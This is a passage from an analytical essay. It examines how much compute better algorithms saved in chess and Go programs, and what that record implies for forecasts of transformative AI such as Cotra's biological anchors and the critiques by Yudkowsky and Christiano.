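Two entries rely on assumptions that are not in the sources. The MoGo estimate assumes four billion instructions per second per processor and 30 seconds per move. The AlphaGo Fan estimate assumes GPUs rated at 5 trillion FLOP per second that ran at a third of that speed.

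A saving is a ratio of two estimates, so its error is larger than that of either. Epoch AI labels an estimate "likely" if it is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of ten. If two such estimates have independent errors, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 26, so a calculated 20-fold saving would be compatible with no saving. Matches between two programs on known hardware avoid most of this uncertainty, so they give the most reliable results in the following table.

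| Change of method | Level of comparison | Saving in play compute | Change in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | about 2850 | a few hundred to 100,000 | test games only |
| PC engines of the mid-1990s to Stockfish 8 | below 2850 | 10 to 50 | test games only |
| Handcrafted Go to Monte Carlo search | strong programs on 9 × 9 | about 100 | negligible |
| Monte Carlo search to AlphaGo's policy network | strong amateur | at least 40 | from almost nothing to 10^20 |
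| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero | professional | 1,000 to 100,000 | about 1,000 times more |
| Handcrafted chess to AlphaZero | champion engine | none, up to 190 times more operations | from almost nothing to 4 × 10^21 |
| Handcrafted chess to a small network | champion engine | 3 to 8 in processor time | from almost nothing to perhaps 10^19 |
| ELF OpenGo or AlphaGo Zero to KataGo | superhuman Go | little change | 14 to 50 times less |
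| AlphaZero to Braun's program | about 3250 among engines | unknown | less, by a factor below 70 |
| AlphaZero's search to no search | 2300 to 2350 | from twice as many operations to 25 times fewer | half to 8 times as much |

Compute per move fell most between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. When AlphaGo Zero played its network's first choice, it used about 40,000 times fewer operations per move than AlphaGo Fan and was only 89 Elo points weaker. Perhaps ten evaluations per move would have closed that gap, still with 4,000 times fewer operations. AlphaGo Zero's extra training took as many operations as AlphaGo Fan would have needed for 100 to 230 million moves, or one to two million games. Counting training, AlphaGo Zero therefore used far more compute than AlphaGo Fan if each played only a handful of matches.

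In chess, the shift to self-play neural networks increased compute. AlphaZero used 60 to 190 times as many operations as Stockfish 8, even with a tenth of the thinking time. The multiple at equal strength is lower, because AlphaZero was still ahead at that time limit. Handcrafted evaluation already worked well in chess, so a large network had less room to improve on it.

The estimate of at least 40 for AlphaGo's policy network comes from its games against Pachi, an older Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 playouts per move. If those playouts had been as fast as AlphaGo's, they would have taken 40 to 60 seconds on one processor core, or more than 10^11 instructions. One evaluation by the network took about 3 milliseconds on a GPU, or a few billion FLOP. The network won 85% of the games, so Pachi would have needed more playouts to match it.

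The last row relies on interpolation. AlphaZero's network was rated 1853 with 29 evaluations per move and 2502 with 400 simulations. If the rating rose steadily between those points, the program would have needed about 650 billion FLOP per move to match the larger Leela-style transformer, which used 26 billion.

Some methods can't be compared at the same level of play. Neither handcrafted nor Monte Carlo programs ever reached professional strength on the full Go board, and their gains from extra compute were shrinking, so nobody knows how much they would have needed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, argues that leaving out such cases makes measured savings too small. They suggest that an earlier method, the game-playing network DQN, might have needed 1,000 or more times AlphaGo's training compute to reach AlphaGo's level.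 This is a guess about the savings when a capability first appears, which comparisons at equal strength can't measure because they can only begin afterward.

### The estimate of an eightfold saving in Go

For their estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the training compute, Hernandez and Brown started from OpenAI's earlier figure of 4.4 times fewer operations for AlphaZero's whole run, and adjusted for the fact that it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

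4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8.

The calculation seems to combine two versions of AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's estimate of at least 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP fits only the 40-day run, but DeepMind compared AlphaZero with the three-day version, which used about a twelfth as much compute. Dividing the eightfold saving by 12 gives 0.7, so the saving disappears.

A rough estimate from chip time gives a similar result. If the 5,000 TPUs ran as fast as in the chess run, AlphaZero needed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to match AlphaGo Zero, assuming the 34-hour training time in DeepMind's preprint, or 1.9 × 10^23 assuming the 13 days in the final paper. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so AlphaZero used between three quarters and seven times as much. Hernandez and Brown caution that their Go result covers a short period and the work of a single group. KataGo's saving is much better evidence that training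 came to need less compute.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones found that ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search on a 9 × 9 Hex board. He also measured how strength grows with training compute on boards from 3 × 3 upwards. He saved 2,800 versions of his networks at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. He then took the strongest version for each amount of training compute. Between random and perfect play, the strongest version's rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Each step up in board size required seven times as much compute for perfect play.

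Together with the exchange rate, this slope implies how much search was worth. If a factor of 15 in search also equals 500 points, a tenfold increase in search adds

500 / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 425 points.

Jones noticed that a simple game of chance behaves much like his programs. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with *n* draws beats one with *m* draws with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), so a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. This is the Elo formula with compute as the measure of strength, and it gives exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares language-model agents against the same 400 points, because that is what they would gain by making more independent attempts and keeping the best. His Hex programs did slightly better, at 500 points per tenfold increase,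 which means that a program with twice the compute wins 70% of games.

The slopes differ in other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago and found a gain of only 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute in both games. They could not explain why this differed from Hex. The cause may be the games themselves, or it may be that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while they changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warned that tuning could change the slopes, so the agreement between their two games is weaker evidence for a general law than it seems.

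Larger networks can even play worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that strength rose with network size in checkers and Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds, but fell again for the largest networks. Oware programs trained with other settings achieved higher ratings, so the networks had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to the structure of these games, in which many lines of play lead to the same few endings, making late positions unusually common in the training data. The largest networks predicted these late positions better, though they matter little, and predicted important early positions worse.

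KataGo's 2019 run is a rough test of Jones's exchange rate in Go. Training time rose 15-fold, from 35 GPU-days for its best 10-block network to 510 for its best 20-block network. The larger network needed 13 to 80 times fewer positions for the same strength, but each evaluation took about eight times as many operations. Play compute therefore fell by a factor of 1.7 to 10, whereas Jones's rate predicts a factor of about 24. The difference is smaller than it may seem, because the estimate relies on an approximate gain per doubling of search.

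The rate also changes with the amount of search. Braun's program gained 469 points when its search grew from 100 to 1,000 positions, 189 from the next tenfold increase and 137 from the one after that. A network improvement worth 137 points would match less than a third of the first gain but all of the last. Using Jones's factor of 15 to convert between training and play compute would be a mistake outside the game and range where it was measured.

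### Estimates from decades of results

Grace tried to separate the effects of hardware and software over the history of six fields, including chess and Go. She concluded that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. For the games, she estimated how much doubling computing speed improves play, subtracted hardware's contribution from the total improvement, and attributed the rest to software.

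If hardware becomes 1,000 times as fast over 20 years, its speed doubles about ten times. By her conclusion, software gains would be between half as large and equally large, which means five to ten doublings, or a 32-fold to 1,000-fold reduction in compute. The 50-fold estimate for Fritz and Stockfish 8 between 1995 and 2016, when hardware improved by well over 1,000-fold, is near the bottom of this range.

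The method's result depends heavily on how many Elo points a doubling of computer speed is assumed to add. Chess programs gained about 50 points per year, so if speed doubles every two years, each doubling must add 50 points for hardware to explain half of the gain. Grace tried to estimate the effect of a doubling from the Swedish rating list's change of computers in 2008, which added 120 points. After subtracting likely gains from the extra processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, she attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubled clock speed. Programmers' folklore put the figure at 60. Across that range, hardware explains between 0 and 60% of the yearly progress.

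David Levy and Monroe Newborn argued for a higher value, 200 points per extra ply, because the best programs gained about that much for every ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. As Grace points out, this would mean that software hardly improved in those 11 years, which is implausible. She also warns that fields with good measurements tend to progress quickly, so her estimates may be too optimistic for software in general.

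Thompson and colleagues instead fitted regression lines to 31 chess programs and 104 Go results. Ratings rose by 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power for chess and 246 for Go. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variance in the chess ratings and 49% in the Go ratings. The two slopes are not directly comparable, because computing power means positions per second in the chess data and FLOP per second in the Go data.

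It would be wrong to conclude that hardware caused 88% of the progress in chess, because the regression also credits computing power with the gains from software that improved over the same period. In the chess data, the logarithm of computing power rose by about 0.14 per year. Suppose that a tenfold increase really adds *b* points and that better software adds *s* points per year. The regression then finds a slope of

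*b* + *s* / 0.14.

Three invented histories lead to practically the same result:

| True gain per tenfold compute | Software gain per year | Slope from the regression | Variance explained | Hardware's true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 0 | 242 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 243 | 100% | 41% |
| 0 | 34 | 243 | 100% | 0% |

If computing power and playing strength both rise perfectly steadily over time, computing power explains all the variance in strength even when it has no effect. The chess data are close to this case, because the year alone explains 88% of the variance in computing power. Computing power explains a lower share in Go, but Thompson and colleagues had to convert ranks and handicaps into Elo there, and errors in those conversions also lower the share, so the difference doesn't mean that software mattered more in Go.

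A check for this problem tested whether changes in computing power between consecutive observations went along with changes in rating. For chess, the slope fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and the variance explained fell to 3%. The 95% interval runs from about −17 to 203, so it includes zero and excludes the original estimate. For Go, the slope fell only to 209 and remained clearly above zero.

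The chess slope of 93 is probably too low, because errors in the recorded computing power pull it towards zero, and these errors have more effect on measured changes. The typical error in this test is also 1,767 Elo points, nearly the gap between a beginner and a world champion, which suggests a serious problem with the data. The Go result is more convincing, but it still cannot isolate the effect of hardware, since AlphaGo introduced a new method and used far more computing power at the same time.

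Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation mainly with experiments in which the same program plays better when given more compute. They add that developers would not have paid for such large computers if they had not helped. Both arguments show that compute improves play, but not how much of the historical progress would have remained without better software. In their conclusion, they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", and the 88% makes more sense as the combined contribution of both.

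## What the game record can say about compute for transformative AI

Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, often start with an estimate of how much compute it would take to train such a system with today's methods. The forecaster then lowers that estimate at a steady yearly rate to allow for better algorithms. The forecast date is the year when a developer could afford the reduced amount of compute.

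The best-known example comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from biological quantities such as the computing done by a human brain. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, Cotra estimated the compute needed with the methods of 2020, then forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to find when that compute would be available. For efficiency, Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, up to a limit. If it starts at *C*₀ and halves every *h* years, then after *t* years

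requirement = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Evidence from games helped set this rate, according to a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, also inferred halving times of 13 to 36 months from Grace's six fields, which include chess and Go. Cotra chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has trained. Cotra added that this part of the model had received the least time.

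The choice matters a great deal. The table starts from an invented requirement of 10^35 FLOP and applies several measured rates for 20 years.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Reduction | Requirement left (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at the 1995 level of play | 3.7 years | 42 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Middle of Cotra's range | 2.5 years | 256 | 4 × 10^32 |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 1.6 years | 5,800 | 2 × 10^31 |
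| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 16 months | 33,000 | 3 × 10^30 |
| An estimate for language models | 8 months | 1 billion | 10^26 |

Cotra's rate lies between the two chess results. At the language-model rate, the final requirement would be smaller than the largest training run known in July 2026.

### Can a steady rate cover a change of method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that no such rate can be trusted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, what researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the available computing power from a graph. A new method may use compute so differently that the quantities in the old estimate no longer describe it.

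Yudkowsky's main example is Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Moravec had left out training compute because programs at the time needed hardly any. Someone forecasting Go in the same way would have had no reason to allow for AlphaGo Zero's training run, which used more than 10^23 FLOP.

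Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's rate to the past. By his reckoning, it implies that a program using 2006 methods could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, and that a language model without transformers could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute.

Neither implication holds up. AlphaGo's single-machine version was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest older program. MoGo gained 60 points from the last doubling of compute that Bourki and colleagues measured on the full board. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed 16 doublings, or about 65,000 times as much compute, to match AlphaGo, and the gain per doubling was still shrinking. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2017 compute levels, transformer language models needed about 77 times less training compute than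 LSTMs, the networks that came before them.

Cotra partly answers this by separating steady efficiency improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and applying the steady rate only to the former. Professional-level Go was arguably still impossible in 2006. But nobody knew in 2020 whether existing methods could produce transformative AI, so a forecast that excludes breakthroughs may miss the most important change. The distinction is also harder to apply to LSTMs, because they already worked as language models.

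Yudkowsky does not offer a better number. He expects the compute requirement to fall as knowledge accumulates, but does not say how fast. In his essay, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he cannot call an estimate both meaningless and predictably too high. He concedes this and says instead that the estimate is little evidence of when AI will arrive, and that he has separate reasons to expect it sooner.

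Developments since 2021 have supported the idea of a measurable trend more than Yudkowsky expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that by 2026 no new method had overturned the Bio Anchors framework, and that researchers could still express improvements as multiples of compute. Yudkowsky had suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Later models based on that design have improved well past that point, but their developers also added training for step-by-step reasoning, so their progress is not a clean test of his prediction.

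Reasoning models may count as a change of method. Epoch AI found that after they appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes them as an improvement as large as the transformer on some benchmarks. If so, the old measurements remained useful after a large change of method, although scores began to rise at a different rate.

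### Gradual gains and adaptation to hardware

Christiano inferred more gradual progress from chess. In his comparison of Fritz with Stockfish 8, about 20 years of software progress reduced the compute needed to play at the 1995 level by a factor of 50, a much smaller gain than hardware progress provided over the same period.

If much of the remaining software progress consisted of fitting programs to larger computers, it could not have arrived much before those computers did. The past trend would then be a reasonable guide to future progress, as long as hardware kept improving at the usual pace. But a sudden increase in research effort without more computing power would bring less progress than the historical record suggests.

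Christiano accepted that the result looks very different at modern levels of play, which old programs can hardly reach with any amount of compute. This matters because Cotra's forecast estimates how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to reach a level that no system had reached. The closer comparison in chess is therefore an old engine trying to match a new one, where the compute savings are larger. In Go, the saving may not be finite, in which case it can't be extrapolated.

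In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano said he knew of very few breakthroughs that had sharply cut the compute needed for a problem people already cared about. Go is at least a partial counterexample. After decades of work on the game, programs went within two years from being unable to play at professional strength to doing so on a single machine with four TPUs.

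But AlphaGo Zero also fits his account of adaptation, because knowing its method in 1997 would not have been enough to use it. The computer that hosted Deep Blue's chess chips ran at about 11 billion FLOP per second and would have needed at least 400,000 years for AlphaGo Zero's long training run. Even Braun's 2026 chess run would have taken it more than 170 years.

### Methods that can use more compute

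Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods built on human expertise help at first but eventually fall behind general methods of search and learning, because the general methods keep improving as computing power grows.

Yudkowsky gives an example from before such a method existed. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, the winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 separate models. Its developers had plenty of data, but until deep neural networks came along, there was no standard way to improve a single model by using much more compute.

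Most of the game record supports Sutton, since learned networks displaced handcrafted evaluation in both chess and Go. But human design still has some value. Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, was rated above Leela in April 2026, and knowledge of Go reduced KataGo's training compute in Wu's tests. Wu also suspected that several of KataGo's methods were becoming more useful as training continued, which, if true, would weaken a possible reply from Sutton that such advantages fade with enough compute.

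Sutton's argument is about which methods succeed, and it gives no yearly rate. It does suggest that developers use more compute even as the amount needed for a given level of performance falls. DeepMind used more compute than anyone before it to reach a level far above Crazy Stone's, rather than using better methods to match Crazy Stone with less compute. The first transformative system may likewise use far more compute than the minimum needed to do the same work, so a forecast of that minimum could differ widely from the compute its developers use.

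### Is chess a fair sample?

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that the chess record is long because progress was slow, and smooth because there was no huge breakthrough. The commenter wrote that in other fields a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while some problems had improved almost entirely through hardware. Nothing shows where transformative AI falls in this range.

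Christiano agreed that board games attract early work because it is obvious how to begin. He thought the chess record was clean mainly because the measure of success never changed, while image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tests. His remedy was to study more fields, including factoring and SAT solving (deciding whether a logical formula can be true).

The table combines figures collected in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) with the chess result from Christiano's test, and shows what each rate would amount to over ten years.

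| Field | Period | Halving time | Reduction in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, experience needed | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1,900 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 1.6 years | 80 |
| SAT solving | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 32 |
| Chess at the 1995 level of play | 1995–2016 | 3.7 years | 6.5 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 3 |

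The SAT figure is a rough inference from a finding that software contributed at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures practice, not compute. The objection is still a serious one, because both machine-learning fields improved far faster than chess. But their records are shorter, and rates from the first years of a new method may not last.

Go is a useful check on the objection because its record is nearly as long as that of chess and its measure of success is just as clear. Yet the methods used in Go programs changed abruptly in 2006 and 2015, so a long history of measurement does not guarantee smooth progress.

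### Training, data and the value of winning

Another commenter argued that Christiano's test leaves out the most important part of modern programs. KataGo, running on one processor core and examining one position per move, reached 5 dan on an online Go server, a rank the older programs could not reach even on large clusters. The compute behind that ability goes into training, which the old engines did not have. Christiano replied that he wanted to know how software responds to more research, and that without evidence to the contrary he expected neural networks to resemble other software in this respect.

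The objection is serious for Cotra's question because the forecast tries to estimate training compute. The best evidence from games is then that KataGo used roughly 50 times less training compute than ELF OpenGo, but both programs used the same basic method. When programs moved from handcrafted evaluation to neural networks, training compute rose from almost nothing to 10^20 FLOP or more, so that change can't be used to estimate how fast training compute requirements fall.

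Games also have exact rules, undisputed results and as much practice data as a developer's compute can generate. No perfect simulator exists for managing a company or running a laboratory, so a method like KataGo's, which learns more from each simulated game, may not help train an AI for those jobs. However, language-model developers now pay for some of what games provide. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent gains in efficiency.

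One way to get better data is to have a strong model teach a smaller one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The same issue applies to Stockfish's use of Leela's games. Using a teacher that already exists saves compute, but a forecast of the first system at a new level has to include the teacher's compute.

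Another difference is that win rates level off near 100%, while an AI that does useful work may keep becoming more valuable. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One has an AI work for a few hours at a time and wants fewer errors. The other wants it to work alone for as long as possible.

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a task, independently of the other steps. It completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving its error rate raises its success rate on the ten-step task only to 95%, but doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing to 138. Under a common scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

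If "transformative" means a fixed level of ability, the compute saved in reaching a fixed playing strength remains the right measure. If the effect on the economy depends on staying ahead of competitors or on taking on ever longer tasks, the required ability keeps rising. Chess then gives little guidance, because phones years ago passed the level of play that mattered to most people.

### Returns to research effort

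Erdil and colleagues ask how much efficiency a field gains from more research. They use a model from growth economics in which *A* is software efficiency and *I* is research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

A larger *β* means that progress gets harder faster as efficiency rises. A larger *λ* means that extra effort speeds up progress more, and *θ* sets the overall pace. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the long-run return on effort. If effort grows by a small, steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows by about *r* times that percentage.

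For Stockfish they estimate an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so doubling the research effort would eventually multiply efficiency by about 1.8. Dividing efficiency's growth rate of 55% a year by effort's 23% would have given an *r* of 2.4. For the four other software fields, the central estimates run from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for SAT solving, with very wide ranges. Ho explains that values above 1 attract attention because, if AI systems did the research, each improvement could bring about a larger one, and progress would accelerate.

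The chess estimate has weaknesses in how it measures both research effort and efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests run on Fishtest, so part of the "research effort" is volunteers' computing power. They measured efficiency by converting Elo, with a factor of two for every 99 points. By that rule, the 631-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 equals an 82-fold gain in efficiency, whereas Hippke's direct match gave a 32-fold gain.

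The data used by Erdil and colleagues do include a change of method. Stockfish adopted neural evaluation in 2020, and its efficiency jumped. To allow for this, they used a form of random variation that permits rare large jumps, but their simulated histories still seldom contained a jump as large as the real one. When they tested the model on the last fifth of the data, they made sure that the data used for fitting included 2020, which a forecaster at the start of that year could not have done. This is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's problem, since Stockfish kept its search and changed only its evaluation.

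### Efficiency trends in language models

The language-model evidence is closest to Cotra's question, and it supports part of Christiano's account. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains in moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from the combined changes was only 7.9. Wu's factor of 9.1 for KataGo is also a product of separate tests, so it may also overstate the combined gain.

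They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a higher level 29 times as much. When they extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the improvements they could account for together came to a factor of 3,360, or 11.7 doublings. The move to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text contributed 10.3 of those doublings.

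Most of the estimated gain thus came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. After the transformer appeared, its measured advantage over an LSTM could grow every year because developers built larger models, even if nobody invented anything. A comparison with an earlier transformer might show no progress over the same years. This closely matches what Christiano meant by software that suits larger computers. It also partly supports Yudkowsky's view, since a single change of method accounts for most of the total.

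Ho points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, but the conclusions are extrapolated to 10^23. The experiments also didn't test most improvements in data and later training stages.

Other estimates of efficiency measure different things:

| What falls | Period | Yearly factor | Change of method included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for transformative AI, as Cotra assumed | from 2020 | 1.3 | none |
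| Training compute at equal accuracy, extrapolated from experiments | to 2023 | 2.2 | LSTMs to transformers |
| Training compute at equal capability, from published models | 2012–2023 | 3 | LSTMs to transformers |
| Training compute at equal capability, with later training stages | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | arrival of reasoning models |
| Price of a given benchmark score | to 2025 | 5 to 10 | not the one that first made the score possible |
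| Cost of a given benchmark score | to September 2026 | 13 | not the one that first made the score possible |

The range of 16 to 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached each level with the least compute. This measures how quickly others can catch up, since later developers can learn from earlier models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 a year when data and model size stay the same.

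The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls for more reasons than the training compute needed to reach it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that this price fell 5- to 10-fold each year, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it fell about 13-fold. Both figures describe the cost of running a model, which drops when chips become cheaper, sellers compete or developers train a small model for longer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate from *The Price of Progress* that tries to remove the effects of competition and hardware, which leaves a fall of about threefold a year. A price series also starts only once some model has achieved the score, so it misses the breakthrough that made the score possible.

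Several of these estimates give a factor of three a year, but they are not precise. Ho's own best guess for training, including its later stages, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Over five years, that range compounds to between a 32-fold and an about 300-million-fold reduction in the compute needed.

Even the cautious figures are well above Cotra's. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumption of 30% a year with Epoch AI's estimate of 200%, the same factor of three. It attributes most of the error in her forecast, which centred on about 2050, to this gap. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

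The retrospective's explanation is that AlexNet's level had become easy to reach and researchers had already made the easiest reductions in compute there, while progress at the frontier was faster. Progress in chess was likewise slower at the 1995 level than at the level of 2013 to 2021. Cotra had lowered her assumed rate of progress because narrow benchmarks might exaggerate it. The game record gave a reason to raise the rate, since reductions in compute tend to be larger at levels that the old methods can barely reach.

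### Observations that would settle the disagreements

Yudkowsky and Cotra disagree about whether one new method can reduce compute requirements by more than years of ordinary progress would. If requirements fall by a factor of three each year, a thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years. A steady rate would be hard to defend if a developer matched a leading model within a year using a thousandth of its training compute, including the compute used to produce any borrowed data. Yudkowsky's objection would lose most of its practical importance if the next major method moved the requirement less than a factor of ten from the trend.

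Such a test may come soon. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the rule of thumb that something that has lasted *n* years has a 50% chance of lasting *n* more and a 25% chance of ending within *n*/3. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Monte Carlo tree search was also nine years old in 2015, and the rule would have given a higher probability to an advance like AlphaGo than the experts did.

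Christiano's account depends on how much of the gain disappears on small computers. Training LSTMs with 10^20 FLOP or more would show whether the transformer's advantage keeps widening as Gundlach and colleagues project. If the advantage stopped growing at a factor of 30 to 80, scale would explain much less of the progress. In chess, someone could write and tune a new engine for a 90 MHz Pentium. If that engine matched Fritz with a thousandth of the compute instead of a fiftieth, better ideas rather than adaptation to hardware would account for more of the record than Christiano thought.

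Repeating Wu's tests at the scale of KataGo's current training would be a useful check on Sutton's argument. In 2019, leaving out the Go-specific inputs and small optimisations raised the training needed by a factor of 1.55. A factor close to 1 today would support the view that compute makes human knowledge unnecessary, while a larger factor would suggest that compute and human knowledge work better together.

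Whether to forecast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability depends on what people will pay for. If most customers switch to cheaper models once these can do the work last year's best models did, the economy resembles chess against human opponents, and a fixed level is the right target. If they keep paying much more for the newest model, the required level will rise along with the compute, and a halving time measured at a fixed level won't predict when transformative AI arrives.
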